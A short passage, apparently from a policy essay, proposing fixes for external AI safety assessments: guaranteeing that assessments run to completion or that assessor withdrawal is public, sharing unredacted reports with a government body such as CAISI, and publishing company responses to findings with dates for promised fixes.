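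Some of these problems would be fairly easy to fix. A company could agree at the start to let an assessment run to its end, or allow the assessor to announce that it had withdrawn, so that no assessment could end early without the public knowing. It could also give the unredacted report to a government body such as CAISI, whose staff could check whether the redacted evidence supported the published conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions about development. To show that findings do influence its decisions, a company could publish its response to each one, with a date for any fix it promised.
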